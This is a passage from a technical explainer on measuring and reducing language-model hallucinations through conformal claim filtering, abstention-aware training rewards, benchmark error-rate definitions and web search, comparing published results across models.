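Setting a penalty is difficult when no one can say what an error costs. A developer may find it easier to set a limit, such as allowing at most 10% of answers to contain a false claim. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a guarantee. For long answers, it can work by deleting doubtful claims:

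1. Collect $n$ answers, split them into claims, label each claim true or false, and score it, for example with a support score.
2. For each answer $i$, record $r_i$, the highest score of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none. Deleting every claim that scores $r_i$ or less would leave only true ones.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and sort the values of $r_i$ from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
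4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores $\hat{q}$ or less.

The guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The reason is that a new answer's value of $r$, which the system can't observe, is equally likely to fall in any position among all $n+1$ values if the new question comes from the same population as the labelled ones. The chance that it is no higher than $\hat{q}$ is therefore at least $1-\alpha$, and when it is, the threshold removes every false claim.

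With 99 labelled answers and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-highest value. Suppose it is 0.85. The revised library answer contains three claims: that the library opened in 1921 (0.95), that Edith Marlow designed it (0.93) and that Marlow designed the town hall (0.08). The system keeps the first two and deletes the third. An error rate of 5% would move the threshold to the fifth-highest value, say 0.94, and the system would also delete the true claim that Marlow designed the library.

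The user loses less information when the scores separate true claims from false ones well. If more than a tenth of the labelled answers contained a false claim with a score of 0.95, which the misprinted guidebook could cause, the threshold would be at least 0.95 and the system would delete nearly everything. It would still meet the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

The chosen error rate can therefore be misleading. If 60 of 100 answers are empty and 10 of the other 40 contain an error, the overall error rate is 10%, but the rate among non-empty answers is 25%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for conformal methods that withhold whole answers. These methods limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which differs from the share of released answers that are wrong.

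The guarantee is also an average over subjects. If three-quarters of the questions concern well-documented subjects and 98% of those answers are free of errors, the overall rate could be 90% even if only 66% of answers on obscure subjects are free of errors. The true rate also varies with the labelled sample, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90% when the sample has 99 answers.

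The central assumption is exchangeability, which means that the labelled and new questions were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking about different subjects or if the document index changes. Lin and colleagues note that it also fails across the steps of an agent's run, because each step depends on the earlier ones. The guarantee also covers only what the labels record. If they record whether a source supports each claim, a claim that repeats a misprint in its source counts as true.

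### Long agent runs

An agent may search, read, calculate and write over dozens of steps. Even if the confidence for each step is calibrated, multiplying them can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example.

Suppose a task succeeds only if both of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds exactly when the same flip of a fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds exactly when the coin lands tails, each confidence is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

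For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

The uncertainty grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36. But the true probability that all 20 succeed could be 0.95, if all the failures happen in the same runs, or zero, if every run fails at exactly one step.

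Errors in an agent's run often cause further errors. If the agent names the wrong architect for the library, it will then look up the wrong person's date of death. When errors depend on each other in this way, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. This dependence cannot explain why an agent would be badly overconfident about a whole run, so developers should also check the agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues looked for such dependence in chains of questions and found a small positive correlation between errors in only one of four conditions.

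An exact product does exist. It multiplies the probability that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } j \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } j-1 \text{ succeeded})$$

Estimating these probabilities takes many labelled runs, and runs without an early mistake become rare as tasks get longer. The formula also holds only if one failed step ruins the run, but many agents can retry a failed search or change their plan. One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards, but no one can observe that during the run.

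Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that the whole task will succeed at several checkpoints, and testing calibration separately at each one. For example, of the runs that reach step 30 with an estimate of 0.7, 70% should eventually succeed. If the checkpoints are tested together, underconfidence early in a run can cancel overconfidence later, just as opposite errors can cancel within a large bin when calculating expected calibration error (ECE).

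The cost rule also changes during a long task, because stopping is rarely free. An agent that abandons a job after 40 steps wastes that work and may leave files or bookings half changed. If stopping costs $a$ points, the agent should continue to an answer when

$$p > \frac{L - a}{1 + L}$$

If an error carries a penalty of 3, adding a penalty of 0.4 for stopping lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65. An agent should make this check before taking an action that might be irreversible.

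### Training models to abstain

A developer can also build a penalty for wrong answers into training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so the model should learn to answer in those cases.

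Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, object that these rewards treat all mistakes alike and all abstentions alike. Their own method, CalibraRL, uses the average token probability $c$ as the model's confidence and gives an answer the reward

$$r = 2Y - 1 - 0.5\,(c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −1.41 with a confidence of 0.9 but −1.05 with a confidence of 0.3. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other responses to the same question. If it answered four times and was wrong each time, an abstention earns 0.47. If all four answers were right, it loses 0.47.

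The researchers trained two small models on questions with five retrieved passages each. They compared CalibraRL with TruthRL and a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The table averages results over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The shares are calculated from the study's reported scores. "Prompt only" means the model had no extra training but could abstain when unsure.

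| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt only | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| | Binary reward | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompt only | 39.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| | Binary reward | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

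The binary reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of wrong answers. The drop in abstention is direct evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument, at least when developers use the benchmark's scoring rule as the training reward.

Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones with CalibraRL than with TruthRL. CalibraRL mainly made Llama more cautious, cutting both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the two methods therefore tie on Llama, and CalibraRL is better only if the penalty is higher.

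CalibraRL also lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.225 for Llama and from 0.399 to 0.259 for Qwen, but the models were still poorly calibrated on the questions they chose to answer. Their caution did not always transfer between question sets. After training on TriviaQA, Llama gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. It also found that showing models examples of abstention before reinforcement learning could help if done carefully. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, a similar first stage lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered by 8.6 percentage points.

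Training a separate model to choose which answers to release may be easier than changing the model that writes them. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches using Qwen3 14B, without retrieval. They tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, adjusting the penalty to match each. Reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement. However, each run used only 504 questions, and a larger run might have done better.

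Their selector is a copy of Qwen with a small set of added weights. They trained it on 8,000 labelled answers to predict, from the question and answer alone, whether the answer is right, then recalibrated its scores on 500 other questions. On TriviaQA, its coverage was 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for recalibrated P(True), and its error rate among released answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from about 16 to 26, while wrong answers stayed between four and five. Recalibration alone could not have produced this gain, which required better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

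The researchers then applied the same selector, without refitting it, to a version of Natural Questions. The selector still beat P(True), but its average score was below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better.

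## Measuring the effect on factual errors

A confidence score can rank answers well without reducing the number of false statements that reach the reader. Researchers count errors with and without added evidence to find out whether it reduces them. Published error rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because some questions are much harder than others and partly because researchers divide the errors by different totals.

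### What an error rate divides by

Suppose a model receives 100 questions about Harrow Vale. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. The wrong answers make up 10% of all questions, 14% of the answers it gave, and 25% of the questions it did not get right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, would report 25%. Its formula is

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

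This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong, which is usually much lower. The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models answer without documents or search. Version 1.1 came out in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower on the new version.

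The table shows three Anthropic models. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is also calculated, from its accuracy and its net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
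| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher than Fable 5's. But the share of all questions it answered wrongly rose by less than two points, and its accuracy rose by the same amount, so the two models had the same net score. Fable 5.2 answered only about one question in eight wrongly, but its hallucination rate of 57% makes its errors seem more common.

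Low rates also need careful interpretation. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly, and about 2% if it got half of them right. A model can also get a low rate by declining questions, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. It is unlikely to answer more questions correctly than the leading models, so it presumably declines most of the questions it can't answer.

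The rate can even get worse when a model improves. Suppose the Harrow Vale model learns the answers to all 30 questions it had declined. It now has 90 right answers and the same 10 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate rises from 25% to 100%, because every question it fails to get right is now a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into an overall index, in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. The improved model would earn 9.0 of those 15 points, down from 9.75. Anyone comparing two models should therefore look at right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

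Tests of long answers usually measure errors per claim instead of per question. For HalluHard, their benchmark of questions on law, research, medicine and code, Fan and colleagues divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims they could check. They sample up to five claims from each response, and argue that this stops a model from improving its rate by saying less. That seems doubtful, because if a response contains only safe claims, so will the sample. For code, they divide the number of responses that contain a made-up package, function or argument by the total number of responses. They don't check code claim by claim because a program can define its own functions, and a web search for one of those would wrongly suggest that it does not exist.

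The same errors also produce a lower error rate when counted per claim than per answer. If 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one false claim. If the errors cluster in a few biographies, that chance is lower.

### Retrieval, voting and verification on the same questions

Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, compared several methods using GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 examples from each of three datasets. HaluEval has questions, each with a right answer, a false answer and background text. FEVER has claims that a model must label as supported, refuted or undecided using evidence from Wikipedia. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions.

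The researchers compared the unaided models with the same models using step-by-step reasoning, retrieval, both together, self-consistency (the majority vote over sampled answers) and self-verification. Every method beat the unaided models on every dataset, though the paper shows the size of most gains only in charts. Retrieval with step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's hallucination rate on HaluEval to 11%. Self-verification did best on FEVER, with about 90% of labels correct, and on TruthfulQA, with a score of about 80%.

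The self-verification results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in real use, because the prompt for that step contained the correct answer from the dataset. A model that has been given the answer "1921" will almost certainly notice that 1911 is wrong. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in earlier work on self-correction.

The self-consistency test also used the correct answers, but this did less harm. The program sampled nine answers to each question, compared each one with the correct answer, and counted the question as right if at least five matched. An ordinary majority vote would get the same questions right if the program could tell which answers meant the same thing. The bigger problem is that the program counted any answer with an embedding similarity above 0.5 as a match, so an answer that differed from the correct one only in the year would pass easily.

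The experiments also made retrieval easier. On HaluEval, the program gave the model the dataset's own background text. On FEVER, it searched within Wikipedia articles that the dataset lists as evidence. Only TruthfulQA required finding sources. A language model guessed the topic of each question, and Wikipedia's search engine supplied five articles on it. The results therefore show the benefit of having good documents more than the benefit of searching for them, which might fail.

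With 500 examples, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the small lead of self-verification over retrieval on FEVER could be chance. The results still show that relevant documents reduced errors, though the models tested were older ones. Kumar and colleagues also found that retrieving five passages worked best, while two often left out something necessary and ten brought in irrelevant material. When they set a minimum similarity for passages, some questions got none.

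### Web search on difficult questions

HalluHard provides better evidence about live search. Fan and colleagues tested two leading models from late 2025 with and without the web search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. Each conversation starts with a question from the benchmark, and another language model then writes two follow-up questions. The researchers used 200 conversations about code and 100 each about law, research and medicine, with at most 1,500 claims for each of those three subjects.

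| Model | Web search | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. These averages mix shares of claims with shares of coding responses. With coding excluded, Opus's rate across the other three subjects fell from 71.5% to 30.6%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 60.9% to 45.7%.

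Two error rates rose with search, GPT-5.2's on legal cases and Opus's on code, but both increases could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rose by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of at least 1.7, and Opus's rose by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. With search off, changing the reasoning effort moved GPT-5.2's legal error rate by more than search did. The rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. There is no good evidence that search made either model worse on these tasks, or that it helped GPT-5.2 on legal cases.

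For research questions, Fan and colleagues distinguished between citing a missing or misdescribed source and making a claim that the cited source does not support, though a single claim can have both errors.

| Model | Bad reference, search off | Bad reference, search on | Unsupported content, search off | Unsupported content, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
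| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated made-up references in both models. Unsupported content was harder to remove, especially for GPT-5.2, which still described its sources wrongly in about half of its claims. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model might find a paper and its topic through search, then fill in the details from memory.

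Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT cited more research papers, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap in unsupported content. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from citing pages it could read in full, and a researcher who needs details from the papers themselves might not get the same benefit.

These figures probably overstate how many false statements search removed. Without search, the models had to cite sources from memory, and a true claim attached to the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Part of the drop from 60.0% to 30.2% therefore comes from true statements that gained a correct citation. That is still an improvement for readers who intend to check the sources.

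Longer conversations had more errors in the subjects that require citations. Each new prompt includes the model's earlier replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared later. In coding, the error rate fell over the conversation, apparently because follow-up questions tended to be narrower, such as a request to fix one function. Tests with only one question per conversation do not measure either effect.

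Whether a model guesses or abstains also depends on the kind of question. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains nothing about a made-up title but just enough about an obscure real one to prompt a guess. Tests built on invented items may therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be on questions about obscure real subjects, such as a small town's library.

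Search has nearly solved the problem on easier questions. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 27% of SimpleQA correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues cite 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. There is little room left to improve, since about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong. The two GPT-4o figures come from different evaluators and slightly different models, but the gap of 63 percentage points is too large for those differences to explain.

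### Browsing on and off in OpenAI's models

OpenAI tested GPT-5-thinking and several other models on long answers with browsing disabled. The prompts came from LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented concepts and objects, and from FActScore's set of biographies. OpenAI also published results with browsing enabled for five of the models, four of which are in the table.

| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
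|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | Off | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| | On | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | Off | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| | On | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Browsing reduced errors most on subjects the model had learned little about. The clearest case is o4-mini, a small model that presumably learned little about most people. With browsing, its error rate on biographies fell from 37.7% to 5.1%. On general concepts, which it had learned fairly well, its error rate rose slightly.

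These rates are far below HalluHard's, even for closely related models. LongFact's subjects are well covered on the web, while HalluHard's questions are designed to require specialist detail with citations. Neither set of figures is a model's "true" hallucination rate, so the most useful test for a developer is the one that most resembles their users' questions.

Published error rates can also change because of how the company runs the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Between early launch day and that afternoon, the hallucination rate listed for Astra fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of performance. The models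 had not changed, but Sol's listed rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. Small differences between published rates therefore deserve little weight, especially when the rates come from separate announcements.

### Better search or better models

Users who switch from an old chatbot to a new one usually get a stronger model and better search together. Separating the effects of the two requires results for both models with and without search, which OpenAI's biography figures include.

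| | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |

In this test, browsing cut the error rate to about a quarter of its original level for both o3 and GPT-5-thinking. Switching from o3 to GPT-5-thinking cut it to about a sixth, with or without browsing, so GPT-5-thinking made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with browsing. Browsing lowered the error rate by 18.5 percentage points for o3 but only 2.7 for GPT-5-thinking. A study of an older model will therefore tend to overstate how many errors retrieval would remove from a newer one on the same questions.

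A newer model is not always more accurate, however. GPT-4o came out before o3, but without browsing it had an error rate of 5.6% on the biographies, less than a quarter of o3's.

HalluHard does not include an older model with search, so each row of the table changes only one thing. However, the Claude models also differ from each other in ways that Anthropic does not fully disclose.

| Change | Average hallucination rate |
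|---|---|
| Newer model: GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 64.8% → 53.8% |
| Reasoning: GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 58.8% → 53.8% |
| Web search added to GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Larger model: Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 79.5% → 60.0% |
| Web search added to Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Here, adding search made a bigger difference than using a newer or larger model. This makes sense, because a model can memorise the life of a well-known person but is unlikely to do so for the details of a paper with ten citations. Legal cases were the exception for GPT. Moving from GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered the rate for legal cases from 46.9% to 33.5%, and adding search then had no measurable effect.

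Reasoning did not help every model. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong. In the legal conversations, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different sources at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 647 when it did not reason.

### Legal research and everyday questions

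These results matter particularly to lawyers, because a made-up case can end up in a court filing. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues studied leading AI legal research tools. HalluHard reuses 200 of that study's questions, some from bar exams and some about changes in the law, and Fan and colleagues added 50 more in the same style. With web search, GPT-5.2-thinking still failed on 35.6% of the checked claims and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33.0%.

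Some of the failures are minor citation errors, such as the wrong year, so the result does not mean that a lawyer has a one-in-three chance of getting wrong advice. The models also used ordinary web search, so the test does not measure how a tool that searches a legal database would perform.

A newer test grades finished legal work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judges grade each document against a list of criteria and compare it with the task's source documents. A document that meets every criterion but contains one material hallucination gets no credit. This is much harsher than a claim rate, since 99 accurate claims do not make up for one serious error. It is probably also closer to how a court would react. The test measures faithfulness to documents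 the agent already has, not how well the agent would find them.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to test chatbots directly on everyday questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The graders looked at accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency from day to day, and balance on political questions.

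Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

The mistake about the four nations is hard for a claim checker to catch. If a chatbot states an English rule as though it applied to the whole UK, the checker may find an official page that contains the rule and give the claim a high support score. To avoid this, it would have to detect that the page covers only England.

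With 22 questions, Full Fact can identify kinds of error but cannot estimate how common they are. Repeating the questions daily shows how stable the answers are, but doesn't add new subjects. The charity tested chatbots as complete products, so it can't attribute its findings separately to the model, the search or any checks that the company runs before showing an answer. It plans further reports over the next year.

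### Combinations without a controlled test

The tests with browsing on and off measure the effect of retrieval, but they do not add the other three kinds of evidence one at a time. Soudani and colleagues combined retrieval with agreement among answers, and Sun and colleagues combined it with a second model's judgement. Both used small models and short questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues showed that a model could remove false claims from its own draft, but the model could not search. Kumar and colleagues combined verification with retrieval, but gave the verifier the correct answer.

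There seems to be no controlled test of these combinations in a leading model from 2026:

- **Search and agreement:** whether withholding answers that change between searches reduces the errors that remain after a single search, and how many right answers it withholds.
- **Search and self-reflection:** whether a model that has already searched and reasoned gains anything from reviewing its answer without being told what is right.
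- **Search and support scores:** how many false claims are left after a separate checker deletes or corrects the unsupported ones, and how many true claims go with them.
- **All four together:** whether the full system makes fewer errors than search alone at the same cost.

Support scores look the most promising, since unsupported content is the main fault that remains after search. As a rough projection, suppose that Opus with search makes 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and that a checker has the average accuracy that Hobbs and Hinson measured for GauntletScore. The checker would reject about 23 of the 30 unsupported claims and about 13 of the 70 supported ones. That would leave 64 claims, seven of them unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims would fall from 30% to 11%, but more than a third of the claims would be removed.

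The real gain would probably be smaller than projected. If Opus misdescribes a paper because it could read only the abstract, a checker with only the abstract may miss the error. The projection assumes that the checker does as well on these claims as on an ordinary mixture of claims. A controlled test would need to measure whether it does.

A full test would run the same model on the same questions with each of the four kinds of evidence switched on or off, which makes 16 versions. Researchers should report the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each version, so that readers can calculate any rate they need. Each version should also use the same amount of computation, or a system that samples ten answers will have an advantage over one that searches once. To reliably detect a fall in errors from 10% to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 questions per version, or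 fewer if they compare the versions question by question.
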